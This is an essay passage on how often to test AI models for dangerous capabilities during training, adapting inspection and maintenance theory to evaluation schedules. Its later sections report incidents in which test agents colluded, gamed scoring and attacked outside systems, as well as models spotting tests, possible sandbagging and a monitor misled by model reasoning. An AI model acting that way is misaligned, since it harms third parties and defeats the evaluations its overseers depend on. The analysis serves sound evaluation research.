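Putting this hazard into Keller's formula gives a test density proportional to 1/√t. The area under that density grows with √t, so the square root of T(k) increases by a constant step of √(c1/(2α·c2)) from one test to the next. If a test costs as much as two days of delay and α is 0.25, which means a 16% chance per doubling of t, the step is 2. Starting from a clean model on day 1, the tests fall on days 9, 25, 49, 81 and 121, with gaps of 16, 24, 32 and 40 days after the first test. The earliest dates are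 only rough, because Keller's method assumes that the hazard changes little between tests, and it falls ninefold before the first one.

These tests are not evenly spaced in compute either. The gap between days 9 and 25 is about one and a half doublings, while the gap between days 81 and 121 is a little over half a doubling. This is because the example counts the harm from delay per day, and later doublings take more days. Testing at equal numbers of doublings is optimal only if both the hazard and the harm from delay are constant per doubling. Assuming constant harm per doubling would be reasonable if the harm from an undetected crossing depended mainly on how much more capable the model becomes before someone notices, but not for theft of the parameters, which is a risk per day.

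The pattern also differs between one run and a longer programme of development. If a developer's effective compute doubles at regular intervals over several generations of models, a constant chance per doubling is also a constant chance per month, so evenly spaced tests are correct whether the spacing is measured in doublings or in months.

Reliability engineers have worked with falling hazards too, since some products are most likely to fail when new. Zacks and Fenske (1972), in *Sequential Determination of Inspection Epochs for Reliability Systems*, calculated inspection intervals for systems of many identical parts, in which the inspector replaces any part that has failed. With a falling hazard, the best interval grew from 148 hours to about 170 over the first ten inspections. With a rising hazard, it stayed near 59 hours because the replacements kept most of the parts young. Evaluators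 don't replace a model with a fresh one halfway through a run, so their intervals for a rising hazard would keep shrinking.

The right pattern may differ between abilities, so a developer that simply assumes "later means riskier" might choose the wrong one.

### Why there are no failure records

For ordinary equipment, an engineer can estimate the hazard from a sample. Munford estimates its average up to time t from the fraction of units that survive to t. If 900 out of 1,000 generators still work after 100 days, the average hazard is −ln(0.9)/100, or about 0.1% per day.

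The same estimate is useless for a threshold that no model has crossed. The surviving fraction is 100%, so the estimated hazard is zero, no matter how close the models are to the threshold. Earlier models are also not a sample in the way that generators are, because each usually has more compute, different data and different training methods than the last, and these are the changes that could cause a crossing. Once one model crosses the threshold, the next may be above it from early in its training.

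The dates when lower thresholds were crossed could help estimate the hazard, and so could forecasts from earlier measurements of the same ability. Both require an assumption about how those cases relate to the new one, so the estimate will depend heavily on judgement. In the theory, a developer can deal with this by expressing its uncertainty as a probability distribution or by looking for a schedule that performs acceptably wherever the crossing occurs.

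### Learning from clean tests

In the 1960s, engineers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, faced unknown failure rates. In *Optimal Scheduling of Replacement and Inspection*, Jorgenson and McCall (1963) considered periodic inspection first when the distribution of failure times is known, and then when its form is known but the failure rate is not. Their companion paper, *Optimal Replacement Policies for a Ballistic Missile*, adapts the interval between replacements as information about the unknown parameters accumulates. *Optimal Maintenance of Stochastically Failing Equipment* (Jorgenson, McCall and Radner, 1966) brought this work together and included models for manned aircraft and missiles.

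The simplest version for a training run assumes that the hazard is a constant, λ, of unknown size. Before the run, the developer describes its beliefs about λ with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/b. A clean test on day t is more likely if λ is small, so it shifts belief towards low values. By Bayes' rule the new distribution is also a gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b. The hazard that the developer should use for planning is the new average:

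h(t) = a/(b + t)

This falls as the run continues, even though the true hazard is constant by assumption.

Keller's formula now makes the square root of b + T(k) grow in equal steps of √(c1/(2a·c2)). Suppose a = 1 and b = 100 days, so the developer's average estimate is 1% per day, with a standard deviation of 1% per day. If a test costs as much as two days of delay, the tests fall on days 21, 44, 69 and 96, and the gaps grow from 21 to 27 days. If the developer has the same average estimate but is much less sure of it, with a = 0.25 and b = 25 days, the tests fall on days 24, 56 and 96. The gaps then grow faster, from 24 to 40 days, because clean results lower an unsure developer's estimate more.

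If tests return only pass or fail, the developer can write down the whole schedule before the run begins. Testing for this purpose stops when the developer finds a crossing, so each later test takes place only if all earlier ones were clean, and the developer knows in advance what it will believe at that point. The problem is harder for someone who maintains a series of machines. Fox (1965), in *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy*, shows that leaving a part in service longer to learn from its failure can be worthwhile, because a failure is more informative than survival. Fox expected this trade-off to be much harder to handle for inspection than for replacement.

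Under Fox's updating rule, a developer also learns little from a single run. Survival increases b, but only an observed failure increases a, so a keeps its starting value until the first crossing. Once t is much larger than the starting value of b, the estimated hazard is close to a/t, which implies a constant chance of a crossing each time the run doubles in length. That chance is about 50% if a = 1 and about 16% if a = 0.25. Two developers who start with these different values of a will still disagree after any number of identical clean tests.

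### When the hazard is both rising and unknown

The advice to lengthen the gaps after clean tests seems to contradict the advice to shorten them as training goes on. The two can be combined. Fox uses a Weibull distribution in which the shape is known but the overall level of the hazard is not. If the hazard rises in proportion to time and beliefs about its level follow a gamma distribution, the hazard to use for planning is

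h(t) = 2a·t/(b + t²)

It rises until t = √b and then falls. The gaps between tests shrink early in the run, when the growth in capability matters more, and lengthen later, when the evidence from clean tests matters more.

In the 100-day example, suppose the developer's average estimate equals Nakagawa's value but a = 1. The hazard then peaks on about day 113, after the run ends, so the gaps should shrink throughout. But they should shrink less than before, because the hazard rises by only about a third between days 50 and 100 instead of doubling. If a = 0.25, the hazard peaks on about day 56, so the gaps should start to lengthen in the second half of the run.

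The formula assumes that a single unknown number determines the hazard throughout the run, so an early clean test counts as evidence about later training. If the developer switches from pretraining to reinforcement learning on day 70, or gives the model new tools, the hazard after the change may have little to do with the hazard before it. It would then be a mistake to count 70 clean days as evidence about the rest of the run. It is probably safer to make a fresh estimate after any major change in training, which means a shorter wait before the next test.

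### Planning for the worst date

A developer that does not trust any probability distribution can use a minimax schedule, which has the lowest worst-case expected cost. Derman (1961) derived one for a system that is certain to fail by a known deadline, when nothing else is known about the failure time. Munford gives the formula, which also allows for inspections that sometimes miss a failure.

If tests are perfect, the worst time for a crossing is immediately after a test, because it then stays hidden for the whole interval. A crossing at the start of the kth interval has a total cost of c1·k plus c2 times the length of that interval. The minimax schedule makes this worst-case cost the same for every interval. Each further test adds c1, so each interval must be shorter than the one before it by c1/c2. The optimal recurrence gives the same intervals when the crossing is equally likely on every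 date.

A training run needs a test on its last day, unlike Derman's system, which is known to have failed by the deadline. With that final test included, and each test counted as equal to two days of undetected crossing, the minimax schedule for a 100-day run has ten tests, on days 19, 36, 51, 64, 75, 84, 91, 96, 99 and 100. The total loss, including the tests, never exceeds the equivalent of 21 days of undetected crossing. Under Nakagawa's four-test plan, it could reach 46 if the crossing came right at the start.

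If the developer's best guess was right, this guarantee raises the expected cost. Under Nakagawa's rising hazard, the minimax schedule has an expected cost of 17.2 instead of 12.2. It would also be hard to justify full evaluations as close together as the last few, on days 96, 99 and 100. The method counts money already spent on tests as part of the damage from a late crossing, so it schedules late tests close together to detect the crossing quickly. The calculation uses no evidence about the danger of late training.

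Keller also gives a minimax solution for the continuous density. If the average delay is half an interval, the cost is the same for every crossing date only when the gap at time t in a run of length L is 2√((c1/c2)·(L − t)). In the same 100-day run, the gap is 28 days at the start, 20 at the midpoint and 9 when ten days remain. These gaps are longer than in Derman's schedule because a crossing in the middle of an interval is detected after a shorter delay than one right after a test. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* treats the problem as a game in which the inspector has a fixed number of inspections and randomises their dates so that an opponent cannot choose the worst moment.

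Assuming complete ignorance is usually too pessimistic. *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information* (Roeloffs, 1963) assumes that the planner knows one percentile of the failure distribution, such as the date by which failure has a 10% chance, and derives the minimax schedule for an operation that ends at a fixed time or when an inspection finds a failure. A developer might be able to supply one such number even if it could not defend a full hazard curve. In the extreme case where the developer can rule out a crossing in the first 50 days, the minimax schedule for the rest of the run needs seven tests instead of ten, and the worst-case cost falls from 21 to about 15.

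## Tests that miss, do harm or are anticipated

The schedules so far assume that a test always finds a crossing and does no damage, and that nobody takes advantage of knowing its date. AI evaluations can violate each of these assumptions. Random misses are a reason to test more often. But if a test cannot detect an ability, repeating it wastes money, and the developer needs a different test. Several evaluations in 2026 also caused harm, which the schedule should take into account. Random test dates help only when somebody can hide a crossing on the day of the test.

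### Random misses

Suppose each test finds an existing crossing with probability p, independently of the other tests. The first test after the crossing comes half an interval later on average. Each miss adds a whole interval, and the average number of misses is (1 − p)/p. The average delay is therefore

T/2 + T(1 − p)/p = T(2 − p)/(2p)

There are still about 1/(λT) tests before the crossing, so the expected cost is roughly

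c1/(λT) + c2·T(2 − p)/(2p)

This leaves out the tests after the crossing, because their average number, 1/p, does not depend on the interval. The cost is lowest at

T = √(2c1·p/(λc2(2 − p)))

which is the square-root rule with a correction for misses. The table applies it to the earlier example, with a hazard of 1% per day and a test that costs as much as two days of undetected crossing.

| Chance that a test finds the crossing | Best interval | Average delay | Approximate total cost |
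|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 days | 10 days | 20 |
| 90% | 18.1 days | 11.1 days | 22.1 |
| 70% | 14.7 days | 13.6 days | 27.3 |
| 50% | 11.5 days | 17.3 days | 34.6 |
| 20% | 6.7 days | 30 days | 60 |

More frequent testing makes up for only part of the loss. At p = 50%, a developer that kept to the 20-day interval would have a cost of 40. The shorter interval reduces this to 34.6, compared with 20 for a perfect test.

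Misses matter more under a probability limit. With p = 50%, the interval that meets the earlier 5% limit falls from 10 days to about 3.3 days, because the average delay for a given interval is three times as long.

The formula also helps in choosing between many shallow tests and a few thorough ones. The lowest cost depends on c1·(2 − p)/p, so better elicitation that raises p from 50% to 90% is worthwhile if each test then costs less than about two and a half times as much. Running the 50% test twice on the same checkpoint doubles the cost but raises the detection rate only to 75%, which makes it about 5% more expensive overall than spreading the same kind of test over more dates.

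When tests can miss failures, even spacing is no longer optimal at a constant hazard. Kaio and Osaki show that the first interval should be longer than the rest, which are equal. At the start of the run, the developer knows that the model is below the threshold. After a clean test it is less sure, because the test may have missed a crossing, so the next test should come sooner. In their example, one test counts as much as 2.5 time units of delay, the hazard is 2% per unit and tests miss 10% of failures. The first interval is 15.11 units and the rest are 13.37.

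The difference grows with the miss rate. For the 50% test in the table, the same conditions give a first interval of 22.5 days and later intervals of 10.6 days. The first interval is longer than the 19.4 days for a perfect test because an early test that may well miss is less worth running. If this developer tested every 11.5 days instead, the chance that the model had already crossed the threshold would be about 6% just after the first clean test and rise towards 12% after many clean tests.

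When the hazard changes over time, Kaio and Osaki's approximate density accounts for misses by multiplying the test frequency at every point by √((2 − p)/p), where p is the probability that a test detects a failure. In Nakagawa's 100-day run with a rising hazard, using a test that detects failures only half the time would raise the number of tests from about four to about seven. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (Parmigiani, 1996) uses dynamic programming to give an exact solution for tests that can miss and take time, choosing each test date on the assumption that the best decisions will follow. The solution covers any failure distribution, including those for which Munford had found no theory twenty years earlier. The approximation is probably good enough for AI, where only coarse estimates are available.

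All of these results depend on later tests catching what earlier ones miss. No later test in the run follows the last one before release, so a developer with a limited elicitation budget has good reason to spend more of it on that test.

### Misses that repeat

All twelve visits to the disabled generator at Clinton missed the problem. If each visit had an independent 50% chance of finding it, the chance of this happening would have been about 1 in 4,000. It is much more likely that the visits shared a flaw, such as a routine that did not include reading the air gauges.

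Repeated AI evaluations can also share a flaw. If the testers lack a tool that the model needs to show an ability, every run will come back clean, even if the model has the ability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and a 20% chance that its test, otherwise perfect, cannot detect the ability. A clean result lowers the chance of a crossing to about 8%. Further clean results from the same test leave it there.

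This reverses the advice on frequency. Imagine a test that finds half of all crossings because it has a 50% chance of being blind for the whole run. In a 100-day run with the usual example's costs and hazard, the best interval is about 32 days, compared with 11.5 days if the same 50% came from random misses. Half of the time the tests achieve nothing, and the developer goes on paying for them until the run ends. The blind cases also leave an average loss of about 18 days of undetected crossing that no frequency can reduce. An evaluator who knows only that a test "catches half" of dangerous abilities therefore cannot tell whether to test more or less often. (*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, the model by Bova and colleagues, also makes test sensitivity a variable.)

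Rerunning a test shows how much its results vary by chance, but it cannot reveal a blind spot that every run shares. To find one, the developer needs a test that would fail for different reasons, perhaps with other tasks, tools or testers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) checked whether the company's monitoring systems would have caught three cases in which its Claude models broke into outside computers. One type of monitor, which looks for sabotage and reckless behaviour partly by reading the model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst case because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Running the same monitor more often would probably not have helped much. A different system, which blocks actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably.

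A model might also cause misses by recognising a test and deliberately performing below its ability. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, based partly on an automated review of the model's reasoning.

However, models do detect tests. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the break-ins as a simulation, two newer Claude models took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real situations. But during the original incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation too, so a model's remarks about being in a test are weak evidence that it can tell tests from real situations. These findings don't show a model hiding an ability, but they make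 it harder to assume that models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere.

A developer that has no test it trusts can act without waiting for a positive result. *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system*, by Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante, studies standby equipment with unreliable inspections. Replacing a working part that does not age is normally a waste. But in two of the paper's examples, where inspections miss 80% and 90% of failures, the best plan is to replace the part at every scheduled visit, whatever the inspection finds. The AI equivalent would be to add safeguards after a set amount of training, even if all tests were negative. This seems sensible for any ability that testers are unlikely to draw out, provided the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm.

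### False alarms and slow results

False alarms add to the cost of testing. If a fraction a of tests on a safe model raise an alarm, and each alarm costs k to investigate and dismiss, the developer should replace c1 with c1 + a·k. If one test in ten raises a false alarm and an investigation costs as much as ten tests, the effective cost of a test doubles and the best interval rises from 20 to 28 days. A model that cheats can cause a false alarm by scoring above its real ability, and METR found many cases of cheating in GPT-5.

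A false alarm does more harm if the developer acts on it without investigating. Berrade and colleagues assume that every alarm leads to an immediate replacement, and prove that it is then best not to inspect at all if false alarms are frequent or expensive enough. Levitin, Xing and Huang (2019), in *Cost effective scheduling of imperfect inspections in systems with hidden failures*, model something closer to a training run, a mission of fixed length in which a positive result aborts the mission and starts a rescue, even if the alarm was false. Medical screening has the same problem, and *Optimal scheduling of inspections*, by Özekici and Pliska (1991), includes separate costs for false positives and for the failures that screening should prevent. A developer can usually do a second, more careful test before it stops a run, so it is probably more realistic to assume that a false alarm leads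 only to an investigation.

Slow tests are simpler to handle. If each result arrives d days after the developer saves the checkpoint, and training continues in the meantime, every detection comes d days later. This adds c2·d to the expected cost whatever the interval is, so at a constant hazard the best interval stays the same. Kaio and Osaki's approximation lengthens the interval by about 7% for a two-week test in the example, because it includes the cost of further tests run while a result is pending.

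A two-week wait for results raises the average delay in the example from 10 days to 24 and the total cost from 20 to 34, which is about as bad as missing half of all crossings at random. Speeding up the analysis could therefore be worth more than adding test dates.

Near the end of a run, the wait for test results does affect the schedule. If a test takes 14 days, the developer must save a checkpoint by day 86 of a 100-day run to have the result by the end. It can test that checkpoint and leave the last two weeks of training untested, or test the final model and postpone the release. Postponing is safer for abilities that do most of their harm after release.

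### Tests that cause harm

An inspection can damage what it examines. *Optimal Inspection Schedules for Failure Detection*, by Wattanapanom and Shaw (1979), describes a system in which each test raises the failure rate for the rest of the system's life. If every test raised the rate by 5%, for example, it would be 63% higher after ten tests. The paper gives algorithms for finding the best test dates when the failure time has a uniform or an exponential distribution. In *A Hazardous-Inspection Model*, Butler (1979) considers a sound device that an inspection may impair.

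Neither inspection model fits AI well if taken literally. Testers work on a copy of the AI model, so testing doesn't change the model in training. Testing would make that model cross a threshold sooner only if the developer then trained it on something like the test tasks. But the underlying point still applies, because a test of dangerous abilities can do damage outside the laboratory.

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a large round of tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways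 to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The outline of events is clear, but the exact numbers are uncertain because the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools to read the large amount of material.

Anthropic's four incidents had a more ordinary cause, a configuration error that left Claude connected to the internet during tests built by an outside company. The test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

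The square-root rule can account for such risks in the same way as false alarms. If a test causes an incident with probability e, and an incident costs H, the effective cost of a test is c1 + e·H. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the four incidents. At that rate, an evaluation of 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of causing an incident. If an incident costs as much as 100 evaluations, this risk triples the effective cost of a test, and the best interval in the example grows from 20 days to 35.

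The 2% figure is only an illustration. All four incidents came from one partner's tests, so they are not independent. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no others of similar severity. The risk seems to be concentrated in cybersecurity tests with access to systems outside the test environment. The danger of hacking tests gives a developer little reason to test less often for, say, knowledge of biology.

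Improving isolation is usually better than running fewer tests. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. In the example, if isolation removed the risk but added the equivalent of half an evaluation to each test, the best interval would fall back to about 24 days. Checking that every task has a solution within the rules would also help, since impossible tasks contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

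Isolation has limits, though. OpenAI's agents found a channel between supposedly separate environments, and a more capable model is more likely to find one, so e may rise as training goes on. Some tests also need a live connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there. In all the Anthropic cases, the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Testers remove these safeguards to see what a model can do, which makes a miss less likely but an accident more harmful.

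Spacing tests further apart reduces the risk that a test causes an incident if models below the threshold can also do damage, or if tests can miss a crossing and the developer keeps testing a model that has already crossed. Both conditions seem realistic for cybersecurity. If neither were true, longer intervals would not reduce the risk, because exactly one test in a run would involve a dangerous model however long the interval.

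The damage from a test can also stay hidden. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, while collecting transcripts for METR. Deciding how often to review risky tests is therefore a second inspection problem for the developer that runs them.

### When someone knows the dates

Unlike equipment, people may try to make a good impression on inspection day. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which the inspected party responds to the inspector's plan and the inspector has to allow for that response.

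Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, gives the example of a taxpayer who hides income. If the taxpayer knows the date of the next check, he can start paying just before it and stop afterwards, so checks on fixed dates find almost nothing. Viscolani proposes checking at random times, so that the time since the last check doesn't help predict the next one.

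With random checks of this kind, a failure stays hidden on average for a full average gap between checks, instead of half the gap as with fixed dates, because it is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. The best average gap is √(c1/(λc2)), or about 14 days in the example, and the total cost is about 41% higher than with fixed dates every 20 days. A developer could get some unpredictability for only about 8% more than the cost of fixed dates by testing on a random day in each block of 18 or 19 days. But after an early test, everyone knows that no other will follow until the block ends.

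A field experiment supports the worry about predictable dates. In *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak worked with the Chilean authorities during a September ban on selling hake, an endangered fish. They varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited markets, and sent undercover shoppers to check whether hake was still on sale. Vendors hid the fish, or froze it and claimed to have caught it in August. Random visits reduced illegal sales much more than predictable ones. More frequent visits backfired, apparently because vendors learned the inspectors' routine faster.

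The effect is smaller in American nursing homes, but it has serious consequences. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) find that homes put in less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival follows the same pattern. They estimate that making inspection dates unpredictable would increase effort as much as carrying out 12% more inspections.

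Fixed inspection dates can be better than random ones, even when the inspected party has its own interests. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that checks a firm's quality. If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are best, because a random check may come so soon after the last one that there is little to learn. If it mainly wants the firm to make an effort, random checks are best. When both matter, the best plan is a fixed period without checks after each inspection, then a check at a random time.

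A developer that tests its own model to learn what it can do is in the first position and should normally use fixed dates. It resembles the taxpayer only when somebody else, such as a regulator, is inspecting and an unwelcome result would harm the developer. Even then, a crossing differs from unpaid tax because the model normally still has the ability at the next test. If the developer could choose only when the crossing happened, it would choose a time just after a test, which is the worst case that a minimax schedule already allows for. In the example, fixed tests every 14 days would limit the delay to 14 days, which is no worse than the average delay under fully random checks. Random dates help if the developer can also change what the inspector sees on the day, for instance by handing over a weaker checkpoint.

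*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this kind of behaviour in AI audits. In the simulation, an auditor examines four of twelve rounds of reports. If a company knows which rounds will be examined, it reports honestly in those and misreports in the rest, so the auditor sees no discrepancy. Drawing the rounds at random makes no difference if the company learns the draw in advance, but keeping the draw secret exposes the company. By simple counting, if three of the twelve reports were false, a secret draw of four would have about a 75% chance of including at least one of them.

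Burnat and Davidson also show that a company can escape detection even if the auditor examines every round, by basing its reports on so little data that a discrepancy looks like noise. Surprise visits would do little to help an outside AI evaluator who has too little time or access to test thoroughly. The simulated companies follow fixed rules rather than deciding whether a trick is worth trying, so the results show which tricks could work but not how often real companies would try them.

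Unlike a tax inspector, an inspector of AI training can choose at random afterwards which checkpoints to test, provided the developer has to keep them all, with records that make substitution hard. The developer then cannot prepare for a particular date, because any checkpoint might be tested. The drawback is delay, since an inspector who looks back a month may find that the model crossed a capability threshold a month ago.

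To hide an ability, a model would need some reason to do so and enough skill to recognise a test and underperform convincingly. Unlike a developer, it would not need to know the schedule, because a checkpoint behaves the same way whichever day the testers run it. Random test dates would therefore not prevent this. The developer would have to vary the content of the tests and make them hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

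## Setting the next test by the last result

The schedules so far use only whether each past test found a crossing. With condition-based inspection, a developer also uses the score, and waits longer after a low score than after a high one. The developer can then learn that a crossing is near, instead of only finding out sooner that one has happened. This works well if the score rises gradually and gives warning before the dangerous ability appears. If abilities can also arrive in sudden jumps, even a very low score justifies only a limited wait.

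### The chance of crossing before the next test

Suppose a model's score rises by μ points per day on average, with random ups and downs. The Wiener process, a common model of wear, gives the change over t days a normal distribution with mean μt and standard deviation σ√t. *LAST-RAG* (2026) notes that this process is especially useful for readings that fluctuate or do not rise steadily. Engineers often use a gamma process instead for wear that can only increase, such as corrosion. Test scores can fall from one checkpoint to the next, so the Wiener process seems to suit them better.

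If the model is d points below the threshold, the average wait until the crossing is d/μ days. The wait follows what *On competing risk and degradation processes* identifies as an inverse Gaussian distribution, and the chance of a crossing within t days is

F(t) = Φ((μt − d)/(σ√t)) + e^(2μd/σ²)·Φ(−(μt + d)/(σ√t))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term is the chance that the score is above the threshold on day t. The second term adds the chance that the score crossed the threshold earlier and has since dropped back below it.

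Under the rule of bounded failure probability, the planner chooses a limit, Q, and schedules the next inspection for the day when the chance of failure, given the latest measurement, reaches Q. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (Soltani, 2018) applies the rule to machine parts whose wear follows a gamma process.

Suppose the score rises by 1 point per day with noise of 2 points per square-root day, and Q is 5%. For a model 40 points below the threshold, the two terms are 3.8% and 1.2% on day 23, so the next test can wait about 23 days. For a model 10 points below, the terms are 3.3% and 1.9% on day 3.3, so the next test can wait only about 3.3 days.

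| Distance to threshold | Average time to crossing | Longest wait at Q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 80 days | 54 days |
| 40 points | 40 days | 23 days |
| 20 points | 20 days | 9 days |
| 10 points | 10 days | 3.3 days |
| 5 points | 5 days | 1.1 days |

The wait until the next test shrinks faster than the model's distance from the threshold. Over a long period the steady rise is larger than the noise, but over a few days the noise is larger, so a model near the threshold could cross it by chance. A model that started 80 points below the threshold and followed its trend exactly would be tested on days 54, 67, 72 and 74.

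Q limits the risk in each gap, not over the whole run. With Q at 5%, the chance of a crossing somewhere in the first four gaps is about 19%. Munford and Shahani's equal-probability rule also limits the risk gap by gap, but it fixes all the dates in advance, while this rule recalculates the next date from each new score. Soltani uses simulation to choose Q and the other maintenance settings that minimize total cost.

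A stricter limit shortens the wait before the next test less here than it would with a constant hazard. Lowering Q from 5% to 1% shortens the wait at 40 points from 23 days to about 19, while with a constant hazard it would cut the wait to a fifth.

Medical researchers have proposed similar schedules for eye examinations in people with type 1 diabetes. According to MDedge's summary of a 2017 study by the DCCT/EDIC Research Group, the chance of progression between examinations stays at about 5% if patients are examined every four years when they have no eye damage, every three years for mild damage, every six months for moderate damage and every three months for severe damage. Over 20 years, this schedule would need nearly 60% fewer examinations than the routine one. *Use of personalised risk-based screening schedules to optimise workload and sojourn time* reports that the risk is much less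 even under the existing policy, ranging among type 1 patients from 0.6% between examinations for those with no damage to 7.1% for those with moderate damage. AI developers have no records comparable to the past patient data that medical researchers can use to estimate such risks.

### Errors in the trend and in the score

The rule depends heavily on the drift. If the score in the example is really rising by 2 points per day, a 23-day wait at 40 points has a 77% chance of a crossing instead of 5%. The square-root rule is much less sensitive to such errors, since a hazard estimate that is off by a factor of two raises the expected cost by only about 6%.

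A developer can estimate the drift from past scores, but the estimate improves slowly. After 20 days, its standard error is 2/√20, or about 0.45 points per day. If the scores are exact, taking more of them within those 20 days does not help, because the estimate depends only on the first and last scores. *A Joint Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programming Approach for the Integrated Predictive Maintenance* (2022), a paper on power systems, starts with a probability distribution for the drift and updates it from sensor readings. For AI, the starting distribution could come from earlier models, and it should be wide if the training method is new.

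The drift may also change during the run, for example when reinforcement learning begins. *Data-driven optimization of processes with degrading equipment* (2018) shows how to calculate the probability that a machine will fail between two maintenance dates when it switches between operating modes that wear it at different rates. A developer could do the same for a planned change in training, if it had some estimate of the new drift.

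The formula also treats the latest score as exact. If the score has a standard error of 5 points, the 23-day wait at 40 points falls to about 21 days. The effect is much larger near the threshold. A model that scores 10 points below the threshold already has about a 2% chance of being above it, which is almost half of the 5% limit before any more training. Poor elicitation is a worse problem because it makes every score too low.

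### A warning sign before the failure

Some equipment gives a warning without a detailed score. In the delay-time model, a hidden defect arises first, and failure follows after a period called the delay time. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (Drent, Kapodistria and Resing, 2019) credits the model to Christer (1982) and Christer and Waller (1984). It also cites research on real oil and vibration data which found that two working states, sound and defective, are usually enough for maintenance decisions. In the version used by *An asymptotical method to estimate the parameters of a deteriorating system* (2013), the owner repairs the system at the first inspection after the defect arises, or at failure if that comes sooner.

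The interval between inspections should depend on the delay time. If every defect takes exactly 20 days to cause a failure, perfect inspections every 20 days find all defects in time. If the delay instead follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, some defects cause a failure almost immediately. Inspections every 10 days come too late for 21% of defects, and inspections every 5 days for about 12%.

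Testing more than once between the defect and the failure also reduces the chance of missing the defect through random error. If the failure always comes 20 days after the defect and tests run every 10 days, two tests fall in between. If each test independently misses the defect 30% of the time, both miss it 9% of the time.

For an AI model, the defect could be the ability to do each step of a dangerous task separately but not yet all of them in sequence. The developer would need to know roughly how much training usually separates this stage from the ability to do the whole sequence. That may be easier to estimate than the date of the crossing, because the developer could collect data on less dangerous tasks with a similar structure.

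### Choosing between waiting, testing and acting

The models above decide when to look, but the developer also has to decide what to do with the answer. A partially observed decision process (usually called a POMDP, for partially observable Markov decision process) treats both decisions together. The true state, such as the length of a crack, is hidden. The planner has a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it as time passes and results arrive. At each step it chooses the action with the lowest sum of immediate expected cost and expected future cost:

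V(b) = min over a of [C(b, a) + γ·Σₒ P(o | b, a)·V(b′)]

Here b is the current belief, a is an action, C(b, a) is the action's immediate expected cost, o is a possible result, and b′ is the belief after that result. The discount factor γ gives later costs less weight.

As an example of a single step with made-up costs, suppose a test costs 2, adding safeguards costs 30, and leaving a model that has crossed the threshold without safeguards until the next decision costs 200. If p is the chance that the model has already crossed, waiting has an expected cost of 200p and adding safeguards immediately costs 30. A perfect test, followed by safeguards if it is positive, has an expected cost of 2 + 30p. Waiting is then best if p is below 1.2%, adding safeguards without a test is best if p is above 93%, and testing is best in between. If the test finds only half of all crossings, its expected cost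 rises to 2 + 115p and testing is best only between 2.4% and 24%, so a poor test is a reason to add safeguards earlier.

In *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components*, Morato, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2020) compared this method with two simpler rules: inspecting at fixed intervals, and inspecting just before the yearly failure probability reached a limit. Both rules required a repair after any detection. They optimised the interval and the limit, so the comparison was with the best version of each rule. They simulated a fatigue crack in a steel-like component over 30 years, with failure when the crack grew through a 20 mm plate. Each year the planner could do nothing, inspect or repair. An inspection found a 2 mm crack about 22% of the time and a 16 mm crack about 86% of the time.

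| Cost of inspection / repair / failure | Decision process | Fixed intervals | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 100 / 10,000 | 58.35 | 69.17 (+18%) | 65.62 (+12%) |
| 1 / 50 / 1,000 | 12.45 | 17.06 (+37%) | 16.69 (+34%) |
| 1 / 10 / 100 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

In the last case, inspections were not worth their cost, so all the methods did nothing. Across the other cases, including a separate set of simulations, the simpler rules cost 11% to 37% more than the decision process.

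Much of this difference came from the response to a result rather than the inspection dates. The decision process sometimes called for a second inspection before an expensive repair. When Morato and colleagues changed the simpler rules to require two detections in a row, the extra cost in the middle case fell from about 31% to 14% for fixed intervals, and from 32% to 7% for the risk limit. A developer could get a similar benefit, without solving a decision process, by confirming a positive result before stopping a run.

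The study also tested a more detailed inspection that cost twice as much and graded the damage on a five-level scale. The cheaper pass-or-fail inspection gave a lower total cost with fixed intervals, but the detailed inspection was better with the risk limit. Detailed results are therefore more valuable when the planner can use them to choose the next date.

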